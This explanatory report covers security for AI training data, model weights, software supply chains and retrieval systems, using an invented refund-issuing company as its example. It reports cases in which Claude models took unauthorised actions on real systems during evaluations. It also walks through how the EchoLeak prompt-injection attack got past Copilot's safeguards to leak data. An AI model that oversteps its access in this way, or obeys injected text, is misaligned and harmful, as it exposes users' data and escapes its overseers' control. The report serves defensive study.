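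When a model misbehaves, investigators can search its training data for text that matches its output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data are public. An index sorts every position in the 4.6 trillion tokens by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words, so the tool can find a phrase without reading all the data. The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps the most distinctive and retrieves up to ten documents for each. Tracing answers that averaged 458 tokens took 4.46 seconds each on a server with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage.

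The matches are exact, but the documents are not always relevant. An AI judge gave the top document an average relevance score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3. Liu and colleagues also warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. Reworded sources are harder to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that the tool was ineffective at tracing code passages longer than 15 tokens when the variables had been renamed. An improper refund may leave no distinctive sentence to search for, although investigators who know the trigger can search for that instead.

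Influence estimates address causes more directly. They ask how much an answer would change if one training example had been missing. The surest way to find out is to retrain the model without that example, which is far too expensive to repeat for millions of examples. The classical shortcut uses gradients, which describe how a piece of text would push each of the model's weights during training. For a training example *z* and a suspicious answer *q*, the estimate is:

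influence(*z*, *q*) ≈ *g*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

Here *g* is the gradient, and *H* is a table describing how the training error curves as the weights change. A high score means that, after adjusting for this curvature, learning from the example would make the answer more likely. For a model with 7 billion weights, *H* has 49 quintillion entries, so practical methods have to approximate it.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found these estimates unstable, and inaccurate on larger networks. *dattri-LLM* (2026) compared estimates with the results of retraining on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Keeping more detail in one of the approximations made its rankings more accurate but took longer. Each comparison covered only 50 training sequences, which is much easier than finding the few responsible among 730,000 tickets. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only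 Test-Time Inference* (2025) proposes a method that needs only two ordinary runs of the model per question, using weights adjusted beforehand. Investigators should still treat a high score as a lead and check it by retraining.

The invented company can afford that check because fine-tuning is much cheaper than pre-training. If its snapshot consists of 12 monthly batches, one of which caused the agent to issue improper refunds, staff can fine-tune the base model on half the batches, see whether the behaviour appears, and keep halving the suspect batches. Four rounds are enough to find the right one. Results vary by chance, so staff might run each round three times, for a total of 12 runs. But if the poisoned data is spread across the year, both halves may contain too little of it to produce the behaviour. Staff would then have to regroup the tickets by customer or by labeller, which they can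 do only if the provenance records show who wrote and labelled each one.

### Forged records and leaked details

NSA recommends guarding against forged provenance records with a signed ledger. People can add entries to it but not change old ones, so no single party can rewrite the history unnoticed. The ledger does not stop someone, such as a vendor, from entering a false origin in the first place.

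The best check on a false entry is a second record that the same person doesn't control. At the invented company, the mail server, which has a different administrator from the archive, can record a hash of each ticket on arrival. A program can then compare all 730,000 hashes with the archive and flag any ticket that never arrived by mail or that changed afterwards. A forger would need access to both systems. The check can't detect a dishonest ticket that a customer sends through the normal inbox.

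Accurate records also carry a risk, because the company's records would identify customers and staff and show how it filters its data. Graf and colleagues note that developers who publish their sources and filtering tools may help attackers tailor material to get past the filters, though nobody has measured how much. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their search tool could expose personal information in the training text. Even a hash can reveal what a short record contains, because someone who guesses the contents can hash the guess and check for a match.

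Least privilege therefore also applies to reading the records. The company can replace customers' names with code numbers, store the key to those numbers separately, and give full access only to investigators. Outsiders can receive a summary and the snapshot's hash, but they must then trust the company's account of what the data contain. The company must likewise trust its base model's publisher, and NSA advises caution with any outside model unless its developer gives assurances about the data and their sources.

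## Limiting access to training systems and model weights

After the fictional company approves a snapshot of its tickets, a training program uses the snapshot to change the model's weights. From then on, someone could steal the weights, or tamper with them or the code and tests that shape them.

Theft matters most to developers that keep their weights private. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief pays only the running cost. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that a thief could remove safeguards built into the weights and redistribute the model. The invented company has less to lose from theft because it started from public weights, although its fine-tuned version may reveal details from customers' tickets. The company is more worried about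 tampering, because the model can issue refunds.

### What a training environment contains

Training runs on a cluster, a group of linked machines with specialised chips. The training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. A late checkpoint may be almost as valuable to a thief as the finished model.

| Part | Who normally works with it | What misuse could do |
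|---|---|---|
| Training code and settings | Researchers and engineers | Change what the model learns, reveal the developer's methods |
| Cluster | Infrastructure engineers run it, researchers submit jobs | Expose everything the machines process |
| Checkpoints | Training jobs write them, researchers load them | Copy or replace the weights |
| Reward models | The alignment team | Reward the wrong behaviour |
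| Evaluation systems | Internal and outside testers | Make a bad model appear to pass |

Employees often have more access than their work requires. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, where anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but they can now use AI agents to search it. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories, and that the shared one does not contain model weights.

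### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights gave developers and governments a common scale for measuring security. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, and defined five security levels based on which attackers a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
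| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations |

Each level adds measures to those below it. RAND offers the lists as a rough guide to what each level requires, not as a compliance standard. Its experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged SL5 unattainable at the time.

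### Published commitments in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures that the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic designed them to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by state-sponsored groups, but not states that specifically target the company or "sophisticated insiders". The measures included more than 100 new controls, and 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles.

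Anthropic rewrote the underlying policy in February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July includes a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and provides for external review. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies have similar frameworks. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but raises the concern that competitors will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

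Some of those commitments are conditional. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises measures based on RAND's report only "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are proficient at the threats its policy covers. The evaluation gave the developer's framework a zero for quantitative security thresholds because it contained none.

In December 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarised a Financial Times report that security assessments had placed both companies at or below SL3. Anthropic had acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state-backed hackers. These are largely the attackers it had excluded in May 2025, so the gap had been public for more than a year.

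In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for the highest security level, with advice from security staff at leading laboratories. They want developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and they concentrate on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips.

### Permissions that expire and a second person's approval

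At SL3, RAND recommends that nobody have permanent access to the weights. It suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface with limited output, 50 use them directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Some of its experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. Ordinary users don't count towards these limits, because they receive only the model's answers.

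Anthropic's system grants temporary access to model weights. An employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. As with the ticket archive, one stolen account is therefore not enough to gain access, and monitoring staff have fewer open permissions to watch. If an engineer at the invented company needs the weights for two hours a week, a permanent permission also leaves the weights exposed for the other 166 hours.

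The second approval is useless if an administrator can override it or reach the same files another way, so RAND insists on closing these loopholes. For SL4, it also proposes waiting at least 24 hours before approving a change to the code that controls access to the weights. This delay prevents an attacker who has taken over two employees' computers from proposing and approving a change overnight.

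### Separate identities for training jobs and tests

A training job should not run under an engineer's own login. If it does, the job can reach everything the engineer can, and the logs will not show which of them opened a file. The invented company can instead give each job a temporary identity:

- The fine-tuning job can read one approved snapshot and one base model, and write new checkpoints to one folder.
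- The testing job can read those checkpoints and record results, but cannot change the weights.
- The release program can install only a checkpoint that has passed its tests and that a named person has approved.

Someone who takes over the fine-tuning job could then produce a bad checkpoint but not forge its test results. Thiergart and colleagues' draft is stricter, allowing only tested and signed code to run where the weights are and letting nobody write code interactively there. It puts experiments that AI models design and run themselves on confined machines elsewhere on the internal network.

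Evaluation systems need particularly strong isolation, because testers sometimes switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such tests. The models had reached the internet because a third party's evaluation environment was misconfigured. A program inside the environment could catch this kind of error by trying to contact an outside address before each test and letting the test start only if the attempt fails.

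In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. A short list of permitted destinations would have limited what the model could reach. A check for accidental connections would not have helped, because the access was intentional.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

The weights of a leading model take up far more space than the text it produces in a conversation. Defenders can therefore limit outgoing data to a rate that is adequate for answers but makes copying the weights very slow. Copying one terabyte takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second and about 12 days at 1 megabyte a second.

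For this calculation, RAND advises assuming that a thief needs at most a tenth of the full file, which for a one-terabyte model is 100 gigabytes. A compressed copy can still perform well, and part of a model might be enough to be dangerous.

| Outbound limit | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 28 hours |
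| 5% of the file's size a year | 20 years | 2 years |

The last row is RAND's example of an SL4 limit, which hardware would enforce across all connections combined.

The delay helps only if someone uses it to stop the transfer. Suppose an alert sounds after 10 gigabytes of unexplained data have left. At 10 megabytes a second, staff then have two and a half hours before the total reaches 100 gigabytes, which may not be enough at night. At 1 megabyte a second, they have 25 hours.

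A developer needs to enforce a combined limit on how much data researchers can remove, as well as individual limits. For code that researchers run on the weights, RAND suggests an allowance of 1 gigabyte a month for each of perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte, but all 50 together could remove 600 gigabytes a year. RAND's example of a total limit for the same interface is 1% a year, which for a terabyte of weights is 10 gigabytes, a sixtieth of that amount.

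RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits work and whether they would severely harm legitimate use. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests a way to reduce the harm. Text compresses much better than weights, so a developer can compress the model's answers and set a lower limit. The developer could even restrict the most capable model to brief answers to questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply for the user. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends also blocking any outgoing message that does not match an incoming request.

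In 2025, Anthropic called its own limits on outbound data "preliminary". It expected to lower them until it would be very difficult for a thief to remove the weights before being detected. Work on the limits had already helped the company understand where its data was going.

Small models benefit less from rate limits. If the invented company's model has 8 billion weights stored in 2 bytes each, the 16-gigabyte file takes less than four and a half hours to copy at 1 megabyte a second. But the company can set a much lower limit. If each of its 120,000 daily model calls returns about 1 kilobyte of text, the output averages only 1.4 kilobytes a second. A limit of 10 kilobytes a second leaves room for busy periods and extends the copying time to 18 days.

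Developers that train one model at several sites need to move large amounts of data between them quickly. Thiergart and colleagues would require these developers to carry any data above the limit on encrypted physical media, and acknowledge that this might make multi-site training infeasible.

Rate limits do not protect weights from someone with access to the machine itself. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that runs approved code. Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial AI chips still fall short, partly because their makers do not design this protection to withstand physical attacks.

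### Tying a checkpoint to its code, data and approver

If the invented company's agent starts issuing improper refunds, an investigator needs to know how the company produced the current weights. The following records would show this.

| Record | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint hash | The exact weights that the run produced |
| Run number and job identity | The training run and the permissions it had |
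| Signed code version | The code, and whose key signed the last change |
| Snapshot and base-model hashes | The tickets and the original weights |
| Settings and reward-model version, if any | How the run adjusted the weights |
| Test results and test version | What the approver knew |
| Approval | Who accepted the checkpoint, when and why |
| Copy register | Where each copy went and who allowed it |

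The investigator computes the hash of the weights in use, finds the matching checkpoint record and uses its run number to find all the other records of that run. If no record matches, either the weights did not come from a recorded run or somebody changed them afterwards.

The training program should write these records while it runs. An engineer who fills them in later may name the intended code instead of the code that ran. Retraining may not show which code was used, since two runs on the same data can produce slightly different weights. From SL2 upwards, RAND recommends storing records of sensitive actions in a system that allows new entries but not edits. Anthropic requires signed code changes for its most sensitive repositories, verifies signatures when it builds software, and collects security logs centrally.

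### Insiders and researchers' speed

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Its two-person rule therefore applies to people its 2025 standard excludes from the threats it covers. The rule makes a stolen account less useful, but an engineer with a believable reason and a trusting colleague can still get approval. The logs will then show an authorised session, though outbound limits still apply and a reviewer can compare what happened in the session with the stated reason.

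Colleagues may notice a problem before software detects it. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data.

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to AsiaOne, a court filing alleges that the engineer also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The case does not involve stolen weights, but it shows why an internal assistant should retrieve only documents that the person asking is allowed to read. Otherwise the assistant can become a confused deputy, using its own broader access to retrieve documents for employees who are not allowed to read them. Researchers interviewed in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider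 threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

AsiaOne reported that some OpenAI staff who had raised security concerns came to believe management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and one source said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. These accounts show that security and speed conflict, but they don't measure how much work the controls delay.

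The delay depends on how often people need direct access to the weights. Suppose eight engineers at the invented company each request access twice a week, and each request takes two people ten minutes each. That adds up to more than five hours of work a week. If the training and testing jobs use their own identities, the engineers might need only two requests a week in total, or 40 minutes of work.

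Researchers who study a model's internal workings would find it harder to work under these controls. RAND notes that popular tools for this research and for debugging require full access to the weights, which its SL3 interfaces do not allow. Its most flexible alternative is a computer with no outside connections, kept in a room where electronic devices are banned. This setup is costly and hard to provide for many people.

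Anthropic tries to save time by using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. Text hidden in the code could mislead an AI reviewer, so two people should still review changes to the access rules.

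## Checking models and software that come from outside

The invented company controls its own fine-tuning, but it downloaded the base model and most of the software around it. New versions of both keep arriving.

### What arrives, and whose permissions come with it

A base model arrives as a folder containing weights, configuration files, a tokenizer that splits text into tokens, and a template that arranges the developer's instructions and the conversation into a single input. A deployer may add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model for one task. The surrounding software comes in packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Most packages need other packages, so a company that installs one may receive dozens it didn't choose. Agent tools often arrive as packages or plug-ins too, with descriptions that the model reads. Hashemi Natanzi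 and Tang warn that a supply-chain attacker can tamper with any of these, including the tokenizer and the tool descriptions.

Installed code normally runs with all the permissions of the account that starts it. If that account can read the key to the refund tool, so can every package running under it. Each supplier therefore gains some of the deployer's permissions, and so does anyone who steals a supplier's publishing credential. Suppose the invented company uses 150 packages, and three different people can publish new versions of each, with no one publishing for more than one package. If the company installs updates automatically, 450 outsiders can put code on the server that issues refunds.

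### Files that run code when someone opens them

Developers have to convert a model into a stream of bytes before they can share it. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes formats that store only data from formats that store instructions. Pickle, a long-established Python format, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, which can fetch functions installed on the computer and run them. This lets programmers save almost any object, but it also lets whoever wrote the file decide what the computer does when it opens the file, before the model produces any output. *Beyond F1* (2026) notes that Python's documentation warns against opening untrusted pickle files.

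Hugging Face introduced the safetensors format in 2022 to remove this danger. A safetensors file has a header that describes each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory, and the file contains no instructions to run. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) concludes that this design prevents code execution entirely, but the format covers only the weights file. Some model folders also include Python programs, and a popular loading library will run them if the user turns on the "trust_remote_code" setting.

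People who need pickle files can use a restricted loader, which blocks any function that isn't on an approved list. Few people do, because these loaders also reject harmless models. Qin and colleagues report that one of them, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models.

### Dangerous files on public hubs

Hugging Face hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). In a count published in October, Qin and colleagues found 9,544 pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 Hugging Face repositories. All the repositories were created in the year to June 2026 and downloaded more than 1,000 times a month. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of the pickle files, and labelled 5,840 safe, 2,998 "caution" and 21 unsafe.

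Even the 21 appear to be false alarms, because Qin and colleagues included them in a set of 706 benign files. PickleScan, a scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 files in that set. Another scanner, ModelScan, missed every file in one group of malicious examples. The team's own scanner caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the benign ones, but on a benchmark that the team assembled itself.

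Older models may be a bigger problem than new ones. *PickleFuzzer* cites a study in which monthly downloads from repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025. Many programs keep downloading a model long after its publisher could have switched formats.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged by January 2026. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one project. They also found 419 models fine-tuned from flagged ones and more than 1,200 online applications that referred to them. The recurring patterns they extracted from 1,156 program files included no code that verified a model's origin. Many of the flagged models may be harmless, because scanners often raise false alarms, and a name in a program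 doesn't prove that anyone runs the model. The missing checks are more worrying, because these developers would not have noticed a malicious model either.

Confirmed attacks are much rarer than flagged models. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* cites a project that found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset scripts. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026), researchers manually inspected every Hugging Face model their tool had flagged and confirmed that all were malicious. Some ran commands on the computer, and others gave an outsider remote control of it. The invented company needs only one base model, so it can refuse any model that isn't available as safetensors.

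### LiteLLM, March 2026

The best-documented attacks of 2026 came through ordinary software packages. LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets an application use many companies' models through one interface. On March 24, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes how the code in them searched a machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and login keys, then sent them to an outside server.

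*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM's release system installed Trivy without pinning its version, so it installed a compromised one. All the steps of the release system shared an environment that also held long-lived publishing keys, so the scanner could read those keys even though it only needed to read code. Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's founders, have since begun running tests, scans and publishing in separate environments and replacing the keys with short-lived credentials.

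A bug in the malware helped expose the attackers. According to Trend Micro, it made the malware start endless copies of itself until the machine crashed. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 13 user reports, the first 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI blocked the packages 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload, when they had been downloaded more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the downloads better, since LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute would produce only 68,000 in 40 minutes. The number of victims is unknown because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

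Several records limited the damage or helped show which releases and customers were affected. LiteLLM's team compared earlier releases with their source code and published a hash for each clean one. It also gave customers programs that search their build logs for the two bad versions. Customers who ran the official packaged server were safe because it used pinned versions of its components. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installs fetched whatever version was latest.

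One victim was Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Unconfirmed reports suggested the breach had exposed customers' datasets, so the compromised package may also have affected AI developers through their data vendor.

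### TanStack, May 2026

TanStack makes open-source libraries for building websites. On May 11, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages within six minutes. TanStack's *Postmortem* explains that the malware collected cloud, code-hosting and publishing credentials from any machine that installed it. The malware then used those credentials to publish infected versions of other packages the victim maintained. The French AI company Mistral (2026) found that an affected developer's device had led to malicious versions of Mistral's own packages.

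OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware reached two employees' devices and, through them, some internal code repositories. The malware took a limited number of credentials. The repositories also held the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its applications, so a thief might have been able to pass off a fake app as genuine. OpenAI had begun setting its computers to refuse newly published packages, but had not yet done so on these two.

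An outside researcher reported the packages about 20 minutes after they appeared. TanStack had no alerts of its own, although both release runs that published the packages had failed. SLSA (2026), a project that sets security standards for building software, argues that an alert on packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes.

OpenAI checked for fakes by using signing records to review the software that Apple's approval process had accepted under the old certificates. It found nothing unexpected and reported no evidence that the attacker had reached user data or altered OpenAI's software.

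Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, had a worse outcome. The company says in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that it replaced the stolen credentials on May 11 but missed one. Three days later, an attacker used that credential to copy all of the company's code repositories. Staff learned of the theft from a ransom demand 43 hours after the copying began. Logs from the company's login, cloud and code-hosting systems supported its finding that nobody had entered customers' production systems, and an outside firm searched the same logs and found no evidence of altered code. A complete list of the credentials on each machine might have prevented the theft.

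### How model signing works

Signing lets a deployer check that a model came from the expected publisher and that nobody has changed it since. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, a free signing system, does this for models and datasets. For a whole model folder, the process has four steps:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file and writes the names and hashes in a list.
2. It signs the list with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot create new signatures.
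3. It records the signature in a public log that accepts new entries but no edits. A publisher who watches the log can spot signatures it did not make.
4. Before loading the model, the deployer's software checks the signature and the signer's identity, recomputes every hash, and stops if anything differs.

The deployer must decide in advance whose signature to accept, because an attacker can validly sign a malicious model with the attacker's own key.

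The Open Source Security Foundation's specification for this process allows ordinary keys, certificates, or "keyless" signing, in which a publisher proves its identity by logging in and signs with a short-lived key. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that deployers still have to set up the check themselves.

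A signature protects only the files on the list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) warns that publishers often sign the weights and leave out templates and configuration files, which also affect the model's behaviour. If the invented company compresses a signed model, it creates new weights that the publisher's signature does not cover, so it has to test and sign the result itself.

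### What a bill of materials lists

A bill of materials tells a company which of its systems contain a given component. CycloneDX, an OWASP standard, has a version for AI that covers models and datasets as well as software. The invented company's might contain these entries:

| Component | What the company records |
|---|---|
| Base model | Publisher, exact version, file hashes, licence |
| Fine-tuned weights | Checkpoint hash, training run, signer |
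| Data | Hash of the ticket snapshot; "not disclosed" for the base model's training data |
| Tokenizer, template, adapters | Source, version and hash of each |
| Software | Names, versions and hashes of all 150 packages |
| Agent tools | Supplier and version of the account, email and refund connectors |

When the infected Mistral package appeared, LiteLLM's *Security Update* could rule out any effect on its product because LiteLLM contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs the package. The invented company could check whether its own product was affected by searching a current bill of materials once. Batzolis and colleagues caution that a bill of materials carries the same risks of forgery and excessive detail as provenance records.

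### A valid signature on a bad file

A correctly signed model may still contain a backdoor, just as a correctly signed snapshot may contain poisoned tickets. Listing a dataset in a bill of materials does not establish that every document in it was harmless.

The TanStack packages show the same limit in ordinary software. They carried valid signed records naming the correct repository and release process, but SLSA explains that the attacker's code was running inside that process. A job that handled outsiders' code shared stored files with the release job across a trust boundary. The attacker then took a short-lived publishing credential while the release was running. Short-lived credentials would have made the LiteLLM theft harder, but they did not stop this one. SLSA recommends isolating each build and keeping signing credentials where the build cannot access them. Independent groups can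 also rebuild a package from its source code and compare the results.

### Holding updates back

The invented company should pin its software, which means installing exact versions until somebody approves a change. PyPI recommends a lock file that lists the hash of every package as well as its version. The company can also pin its base model by hash instead of by name.

If an organization doesn't pin its software versions, its risk depends on how often it reinstalls software. The malware in LiteLLM was available for 152 minutes. An unpinned server rebuilt once a day at a random time would have had about an 11% chance of installing it. A server rebuilt every hour would certainly have installed it.

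New versions should then wait in quarantine. PyPI gives three days as an example, which would have been long enough to avoid both attacks. If each of the company's 150 packages has one update a month, about five arrive each day and 15 are waiting at any time. Urgent security fixes wait too, so a named person should be able to release one early and record the reason. Quarantine also relies on somebody else examining new packages in the meantime. The LiteLLM malware was discovered partly because it crashed victims' machines, and a researcher found the malicious TanStack packages.

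### Loading without secrets

After quarantine, the company can open a new model in an isolated process that has no credentials, no network connection and permission to write to only one empty folder. Code hidden in the file could still run, but it would have no credentials to steal and no way to send data out. If a model exists only as a pickle file, staff can convert it to safetensors in that process and move only the converted file to the live system. Conversion removes any executable code in the file but leaves any backdoor in the weights.

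Packages eventually have to run in the live system, and malicious code in them may wait before acting. The process that runs the model should therefore not hold the keys for issuing refunds or sending email. A separate program can hold them and make the approved tool calls.

### Revoking keys at retirement

Retiring a model version is easier if each version has its own credentials. Staff can then revoke every credential on the old version's list without interrupting its replacement, and try each one afterwards to confirm that it no longer works. The list has to be complete, as Grafana Labs' missed credential shows.

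A retired model's signature remains valid, so an attacker or a careless administrator could reinstall the old version and it would pass the check. The company's loading software should also check the model's hash against a list of approved hashes, and staff should remove the old model's hash from that list on the day the model leaves service.

Revoking the signing key itself is more disruptive, because it can affect every model signed with that key. OpenAI faced this problem with its application certificates. It immediately blocked Apple from approving new software signed with the old certificate, but gave Mac users until June 12 to update before it fully revoked the certificate. The invented company could similarly stop signing with an exposed key at once, re-sign the models it still uses, and then revoke the key. If it suspects someone has already misused the key, it should revoke it immediately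 and accept the interruption.

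## Keeping users' documents and sessions apart in a deployed system

After the invented company approves a model and its software, it connects them to its document store and its customers' accounts. One system then serves all 40,000 customers and must not show one customer's information to another.

### Following one question through the system

Suppose a shopkeeper asks why last month's invoice was higher than usual. The software handles the question in six steps.

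| Step | What happens | Whose permissions apply |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The shopkeeper proves an identity | The shopkeeper's |
| Retrieval | Software searches for relevant passages | The shopkeeper's, if designers enforce them; otherwise the search program's own |
| Assembly | Software joins the instructions, question and passages into one context | Nobody's, because the documents are already in hand |
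| Model | The model writes an answer | Nobody's, because the model can use everything in the context |
| Output filter | Software looks for text that should not leave, such as card numbers | The company's general rules |
| Display | A browser or email program shows the answer | The shopkeeper's, although the program may also contact outside addresses |

The company takes tickets by email, and a sender's address is easy to forge. The agent should therefore give out account details only after the customer logs in.

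Designers most need to get permissions right at the retrieval step. The search program's own account can read every customer's records, so it can become a confused deputy, a program that uses its own access on behalf of someone who lacks it. Each time the software fetches a document, it must therefore check whether the person asking may read it. Permissions checked only when staff index the document can go out of date, and if the software waits until after assembly to check, the model may already have used the passage.

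If a developer instead puts everything in the context and tells the model to reveal only the shopkeeper's own information, that instruction is not an access control, because an injected instruction may override it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise developers to treat prompts as "potentially recoverable configuration, not secure storage". They add that retrieval permissions don't protect a secret written directly into the developer's instructions, since no one has to retrieve it.

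Retrieval permissions do not protect information stored in the model's weights either. Moia and colleagues warn that a model fine-tuned on an organisation's own data may repeat personal information or access keys in its answers, so the invented company needs to remove them from its tickets before training.

Some documents need a second check, on whether the AI system may process them at all. In 2026 this check failed in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from an organisation's emails and files. According to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, a coding error let Copilot read confidential messages in users' sent and draft folders, although their employers' policies excluded such messages. Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* includes Microsoft's statement that nobody gained access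 to information they weren't already authorised to see, so the check on users' own permissions had still worked.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented leak from such an assistant is EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found it in Copilot in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who had no login to the victim's organisation and could only send an email. When an employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, the retrieval software could place that email in the context beside internal documents. The email's text could then influence what Copilot looked for and what it put in its answer, without the employee clicking anything.

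According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attacker could obtain any data in Copilot's context, and Copilot could read the employee's emails and every file the employee could open. The researchers bypassed three Microsoft safeguards: a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed external links from answers, and a browser rule that limited where images could come from. The data leaked when the employee's program automatically requested an image while displaying the answer.

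Retrieval permissions would not have prevented this, because the employee was entitled to read everything that Copilot fetched. They did limit the exposure to what one employee could read. Retrieval permissions control which documents reach the person asking, so a designer needs separate controls on where the answer can go next.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published a notice on June 11. A copy of the notice in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) describes the flaw as fully mitigated, with no customer action needed, and lists it as not exploited. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft also began removing some links and images from incoming messages, and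 reportedly let organisations stop Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts. Excluding outside messages restores a trust boundary, but Copilot may then miss relevant information.

The only known theft of data through EchoLeak is the researchers' own demonstration. Customers might have found a real attack hard to detect. In ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that OpenAI fixed in August 2025, the outgoing request came from OpenAI's computers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the customer's monitoring might then record nothing. An organisation using such a service depends on the provider's logs to learn whether anyone took its data.

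### The same weakness in 2026

Copilot had leaked data in a similar way before EchoLeak, and it did so again afterwards.

| Flaw in Copilot | How the outside text arrived | What the victim had to do | When Microsoft fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, found February 2024 | Email | Click a link in the answer | July 2024 |
| EchoLeak | Email | Ask Copilot a question | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Link to Copilot's search page | Click the link | By June 4, 2026 |
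| ReLeak (three flaws) | Email | Ask Copilot a question | September 17 to November 15, 2026 |

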